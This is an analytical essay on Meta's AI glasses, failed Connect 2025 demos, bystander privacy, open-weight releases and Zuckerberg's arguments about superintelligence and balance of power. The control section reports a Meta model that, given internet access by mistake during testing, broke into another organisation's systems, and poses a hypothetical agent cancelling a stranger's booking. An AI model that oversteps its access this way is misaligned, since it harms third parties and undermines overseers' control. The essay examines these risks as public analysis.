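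Meta knew that its glasses could wake by accident. Its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which took effect two months before the keynote, calls these events "false wakes" and explains how long Meta keeps the recordings. But the notice doesn't mention checking for the owner's voice, and Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list no such feature up to the end of June 2026. Outside a keynote, a stray wake phrase will usually start only a few pairs of glasses, which is a nuisance but won't overload a server. Accidental wakes would happen far more often if AI glasses replaced ordinary ones, as Zuckerberg expects.

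Some critics drew much broader conclusions. Tangermann wrote that the failures showed the technology was "far from ready". Sherwood News asked what ordinary buyers could expect if the glasses didn't work for Zuckerberg, who had practised so much with the wristband. Quartz made this argument most carefully. It reasoned that a company scripts a demonstration to show its device at its best, so if Meta couldn't make the glasses reliable then, people could fairly assume they would be less reliable in everyday use.

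This argument is stronger for the failed call than for the Live AI sauce demonstration. The call involved one pair of glasses and a familiar feature, at a moment Meta had chosen. The Live AI demonstration had an easy script but terrible technical conditions, and few customers will ever use the feature in a hall full of glasses that respond to the same loudspeaker.

Defector instead took the Wi-Fi excuse as evidence of how much these devices depend on the infrastructure around them. The excuse was wrong, but the point holds because Live AI relied on a distant server. Once that server was overloaded, the glasses were of little use to Mancuso, even though they were working.

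### Hands-on tests and the case for live demonstrations

Bosworth's main evidence that the products worked was that reporters had tried them. UploadVR reported that several outlets, including The Verge, had successfully made video calls on the Display. Lutz (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* that a reviewer at The Verge called the Display the best smart glasses they had tried. Hicks reported in *Inside the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses* that the wristband picked up his gestures even with his hand behind his back.

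These tests show that the features were real and could work, but not how often they fail. Nearly every reporter who made a single call would miss a bug that affects one call in a hundred, and Meta could have missed it too.

Longer use is better evidence than a demonstration, and in longer use the calls worked but weren't especially good. In Engadget's *Meta Ray-Ban Display review*, the reviewer could see the other person and a preview of her own video, but found the display "too cramped for a proper video call". The people she called complained about the quality of her picture, even though she was on Wi-Fi. The cramped display is a more serious problem for a buyer than a bug Meta has fixed, because a software update can't make the display bigger.

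Bosworth also defended the decision to do the demonstrations live. He said he didn't see the risk, since audiences understand that a room with 2,500 or 3,000 radios running at once isn't like real life. But he admitted that Meta had "missed an opportunity for legendary status". Viewers were often harsher, and Quartz quoted a Reddit user who called it "possibly the worst technology demonstration I've ever seen". Investors didn't seem to mind, and four financial firms repeated their "buy" ratings. However, Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so the ratings were weak evidence of how the firms viewed the glasses.

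Even some critics liked the live format. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Whiffed Its Live Demos at Connect* welcomed Meta's decision to risk live demonstrations but said the event had few original ideas. The 2024 keynote was also live and had a failed demonstration, yet in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024), the analyst Ben Thompson called it one of the best in years.

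Bosworth seems right about the format, because people learn more from a live demonstration that can go wrong in front of them than from a polished video. But the failures have to count as well as the successes, and he was rather quick to explain them away. Zuckerberg kept up the original excuse as a joke. In his teaser for Connect 2026, he promised demos and "better wifi", according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Connect 2026 kicks off in September* (2026).

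These failures are weak evidence about whether Meta can build superintelligence. The missing answer button was an ordinary software bug, and a more capable model wouldn't have kept the development server running. Meta also never claimed that its September 2025 assistant was superintelligent. The mistake about the empty bowl counts more against the narrower claim that an AI helps you more when it can see what you see. Mancuso's assistant had a camera and was still wrong about what was in the bowl, while a phone chatbot with no view of the kitchen would probably have told him the first step.

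## What Meta said and did not say about risk and openness

Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter was mostly optimistic, but near the end he wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns". He added that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing these risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't name any of the concerns. His next sentence began with "Still" and returned to the aim of empowering people as much as possible.

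The remark about open source drew attention because Zuckerberg had been the best-known defender of open models among the heads of large technology companies. A year earlier he had written that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took the new wording as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. SiliconANGLE (2025) went further and concluded that he would keep superintelligence "under proprietary wraps".

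The letter doesn't go that far, since a company can be careful about what it releases and still release a lot. It wasn't a complete reversal either, since Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had said on a 2024 podcast that a big enough change in what AI can do might make it unsafe to open-source. In October 2025, six weeks after Connect, Zuckerberg was still telling investors about "our approach of advancing open source AI", according to Meta's earnings call transcript (2025).

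Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models closed, because rivals can copy open ones. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that this didn't worry him, because Meta doesn't depend on selling access to its models. By July 2025 he was spending billions of dollars to catch up with the leading labs, and he may have become less willing to help competitors. The cautious sentence in his letter could reflect either concern about risk or this commercial motive.

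In the keynote seven weeks later, Zuckerberg seems to have left out both the safety concerns and the caution about open source. Neither Engadget's detailed live blog of the keynote nor Meta's own recap mentions AI safety, open models or the privacy of bystanders. He may have touched on one of these subjects in a passing remark that the live blog missed.

Few people would expect a company to discuss catastrophes when launching glasses, but Zuckerberg had made superintelligence the reason to want them. For most people who work on AI safety, his design principle of taking superintelligence seriously would have to cover its dangers as well as software updates.

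Just after the keynote, he said a little more to Rowan Cheung, mostly in answer to one question. Cheung said that AI glasses would see everything we see, hear everything we hear and pick up some of our muscle impulses, and asked which human traits we should fight to preserve. Zuckerberg touched on privacy and whether AI wants anything.

### Control over AI

Zuckerberg told Cheung that people have "conflated intelligence with an intent or a desire to do something", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He thought AI systems so far had shown that intelligence can exist without either. An AI "has no impulse or desire to create something", he said; it sits there until you give it directions, and "then it can go off and do a bunch of work".

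He was talking about creativity and arguing that people will still have to decide what is worth making, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his whole view of AI safety. But it was the closest he came in the interview to discussing whether people can stay in control of advanced AI. It resembles a common argument for not worrying, that a machine with no desires has no reason to turn against anyone.

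The usual worry about losing control applies even if the machine has no desires of its own. Suppose you ask an agent to get you a seat on a full flight, and it gets into the airline's system and cancels a stranger's booking. It has followed your directions but done something you would never have approved. The more work an AI can "go off and do" by itself, the more of these choices it makes unchecked.

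Something similar happened to Meta. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg in August 2026 that a testing partner had mistakenly given a Meta model internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had broken into another organisation's systems, which nobody had told it to target. Waiting for directions did not stop the model from going beyond them, whether or not it had anything like a desire.

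By then Zuckerberg had changed his account. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published that month, he wrote that any AI improving itself "is by definition directing and advancing its own goals". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI that just sits there, especially since he had claimed in July 2025 that Meta's systems were already starting to improve themselves. The essay's claim looks too strong, because engineers can tell an AI to improve itself and decide what counts as an improvement. But it does allow for the problem of an AI pursuing its own goals, which his answer to Cheung had left out.

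### Misuse

Misuse is the most obvious reason to be careful with open weights. If Meta runs a model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, block an account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can retrain the model to ignore its safety training, and Meta can't take the copies back. Nolan lists misinformation, cyberattacks and biological threats as the main fears. She also gives the argument for openness, that more people can examine an open model and find its faults.

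Zuckerberg didn't discuss any of this with Cheung, and there is no record of him discussing it on stage. This is the easiest omission to defend, because people who buy the glasses get an assistant that Meta controls, not the model's weights. The danger comes from Meta's decisions about releasing models, and it could make the same decisions without selling glasses.

### Wearers and bystanders

Privacy is different because the risk comes from the glasses themselves. It would exist even if the AI never got any better.

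Zuckerberg didn't accept Cheung's premise that the glasses would see everything. He said some sensor might, but the glasses are "not necessarily going to retain it", and he wasn't sure people would want them to. He thought it was important to "pick out the salient bits" and to give people control over that. Then he called it a separate subject and moved on. Later in the interview, he said wearers would also be able to turn off the always-on assistant.

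Glasses that store a few useful facts and discard the video are less of a threat than glasses that store the whole day, because there is less for a hacker, a court or Meta to go through. But those facts may be exactly what someone would prefer to keep private. If a friend tells you over dinner that she is ill, an assistant could delete the recording and still keep a note about her illness.

The assistant Zuckerberg was promoting would also be hard to build if it retained very little data. To remind you of something you promised a colleague at lunch, it has to store the promise and probably some information about the colleague.

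The "people" who get control in Zuckerberg's answer are presumably the wearers. The colleague has no setting to change. She may not know that the assistant is on, and if she doesn't, she won't know to ask Meta to forget the conversation. Zuckerberg said nothing to Cheung about what bystanders could do.

When Zuckerberg himself brought up privacy, he meant the wearer's. He said that people need a way to control their glasses that is "private and discreet and subtle", and that the Neural Band provides this because a wearer can tap two fingers together at their side and "no one would even notice". Cheung joked that teachers would have to tell students to take off their glasses and show their thumbs, and Zuckerberg went along with it. Discreet control benefits someone who doesn't want to read out a message on a train, but it leaves people nearby with fewer ways to tell what the wearer is doing.

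Meta's camera glasses have a small light on the frame that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. People were still arguing about recording lights and cameras in 2026. The light helps only if bystanders notice it, know what it means and trust that the wearer hasn't covered or disabled it. It suits short clips better than an assistant that uses the camera all day. If the light stayed on all day, people would soon ignore it, and if it came on only when the glasses saved a video, bystanders wouldn't know when the AI was using the camera. Audio-only glasses avoid this problem completely because they have no camera, but their AI can't see what the wearer sees.

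### Opening the glasses to other companies

Meta announced one kind of openness at Connect 2025, which was developer access to its glasses rather than open weights. On the second day, Bosworth introduced the Wearables Device Access Toolkit, which Meta (2025) described as a way for developers to extend their mobile apps to its glasses. Apps that use the toolkit can get images and sound from the glasses. Meta released it as a developer preview, so not every app could offer these features to the public yet.

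The first partners planned different uses for it. According to Meta's recap of the day, Disney's research team was working on prototypes that could give visitors tips in its theme parks. HumanWare was building live guidance for blind and partially sighted people. Twitch planned to let people livestream directly from their glasses, and software from Logitech's Streamlabs could send the same stream to several platforms at once.

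Open weights and the toolkit are open in different ways. With open weights, developers get the model itself and can use it without Meta's involvement. The toolkit gives developers access to the glasses' camera and microphones through Meta's software, and Meta can change the terms or cut off access. So the toolkit could make the glasses much more useful without making Meta's AI any more open.

Opening the glasses to other companies' apps affects privacy because more companies can receive what the glasses pick up. Zuckerberg's answer about retention covered what Meta's assistant would keep, which doesn't help much if another company's app has the video. Livestreaming is the clearest case, because a bystander's face can reach thousands of strangers within seconds, and any of them can save it regardless of what the glasses retain. HumanWare's guidance for blind people needs the camera for much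 of the day, but it is also the best argument against simply banning this access.

Meta's recap presents access to the camera and microphones as a source of "contextual awareness and real-time information". It doesn't mention what developers may do with the images or what bystanders should expect, though Meta may have set conditions in its agreements with developers.

### Closing and reopening the models

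Meta's later releases show how it applied the letter's caution. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept the weights closed, at least partly for safety reasons. On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it released the weights of a smaller model called Muse Glimmer.

Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, according to ICTbusiness, and it can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from its best model, Muse Spark 1.2, which means it trained Glimmer on the stronger model's outputs. When Zuckerberg wrote his defence of open source in 2024, he was releasing Meta's largest model, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Size is a poor guide to ability across two years of progress, but unlike that Llama model, Glimmer was not Meta's best model when the company gave it away in August 2026.

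Glimmer is more open than Llama was in one respect. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and SiliconANGLE cited this as one reason Llama didn't meet the definition of open source. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such limit.

Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. This was a bigger commitment than Glimmer's release, because Spark is the model Glimmer learned from. The words "a version" left Meta free to withhold some of Spark's abilities.

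Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that Meta was resuming open releases because Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running", a reason related to the state of the lab rather than to risk. Opening a small model first is consistent with being careful, but he didn't explain what had made a model safe enough to open in August when Meta had kept Muse Spark closed in April.

### The balance-of-power argument

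The essay was Zuckerberg's first long public answer to the questions the letter had raised. He argued that people disagree too much about values for any single superintelligence to be good for everyone. The safest course, in his view, is to give superintelligence to as many people as possible so that they can check one another. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

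The trial example works because both sides do the same job. Computer security is partly like this. Zuckerberg argued that widely available AI would help people find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and defenders can repair a flaw before anyone attacks. Biology is much less like a trial, since one person with a dangerous pathogen can do harm even if everyone else has an excellent AI. He admitted that there is little history to draw on for biology, pointed out that such attacks have been rare, and proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures. If harmful examples emerged, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can adjust a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open model after a harmful example emerges.

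Zuckerberg took the danger from a self-improving AI more seriously than he had in 2025. He wrote that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies commit a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. By his own numbers, this isn't enough, because a system that is 100 times as efficient needs only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the other 99%. With 10%, it would have about 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. The plan can work only if everyone's agents get the same improvements quickly. Zuckerberg expects labs to copy each other's innovations within months, but he also wrote that a lead of two months is "incredibly valuable".

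He also wrote that people won't trust an agent with their lives unless it serves their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, "we will have solved alignment". But people often rely on products that don't serve them very well, including social media, and users can scrutinise only the behaviour they see. Billions of satisfied customers would be good evidence that an agent books tables properly, but much weaker evidence about how a far more capable AI behaves when it isn't being observed.

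Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent cases of AI models hacking other companies and asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something far smarter (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). He wanted governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and to favour tools that people can control. His question is a problem for the balance-of-power argument, because agents can check one another on their users' behalf only if the users can control them. However, a few break-ins during tests don't prove that control is impossible.

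Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but disliked the rest. He told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. This criticism of the plan seems right. Billions of people with agents from one company are less independent of each other, and of the company, than the courtroom example suggests.

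In the essay, Zuckerberg also promised wearers something the 2025 pitch lacked, a fully private mode in which even Meta couldn't see their information, as with encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Axios noted that Meta's policies at the time let it train its AI on nearly everything people said to its assistant, although it had recently added an incognito mode. If Meta delivers the fully private mode, it would address much of the worry about what the company learns from the glasses, but it wouldn't help bystanders, who also need protection from the wearer. Zuckerberg didn't explain how the mode would fit with advertising, Meta's main business. PPC Land found that the essay never used the word "advertising", though it used "balance of power" 23 times.

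Zuckerberg's most concrete proposal was to give Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it wasn't in anyone's interest for him to decide alone. This is better than having no outside check, but it is limited because he controls the company and has a large say in who sits on its board.

The review that the essay proposed for Meta's board also covers only releases. In a September 2026 interview, recorded days before Meta launched its Muse agent, Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that some labs were "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", and called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. If he is right, a board should also review the models that a lab trains but doesn't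 release.
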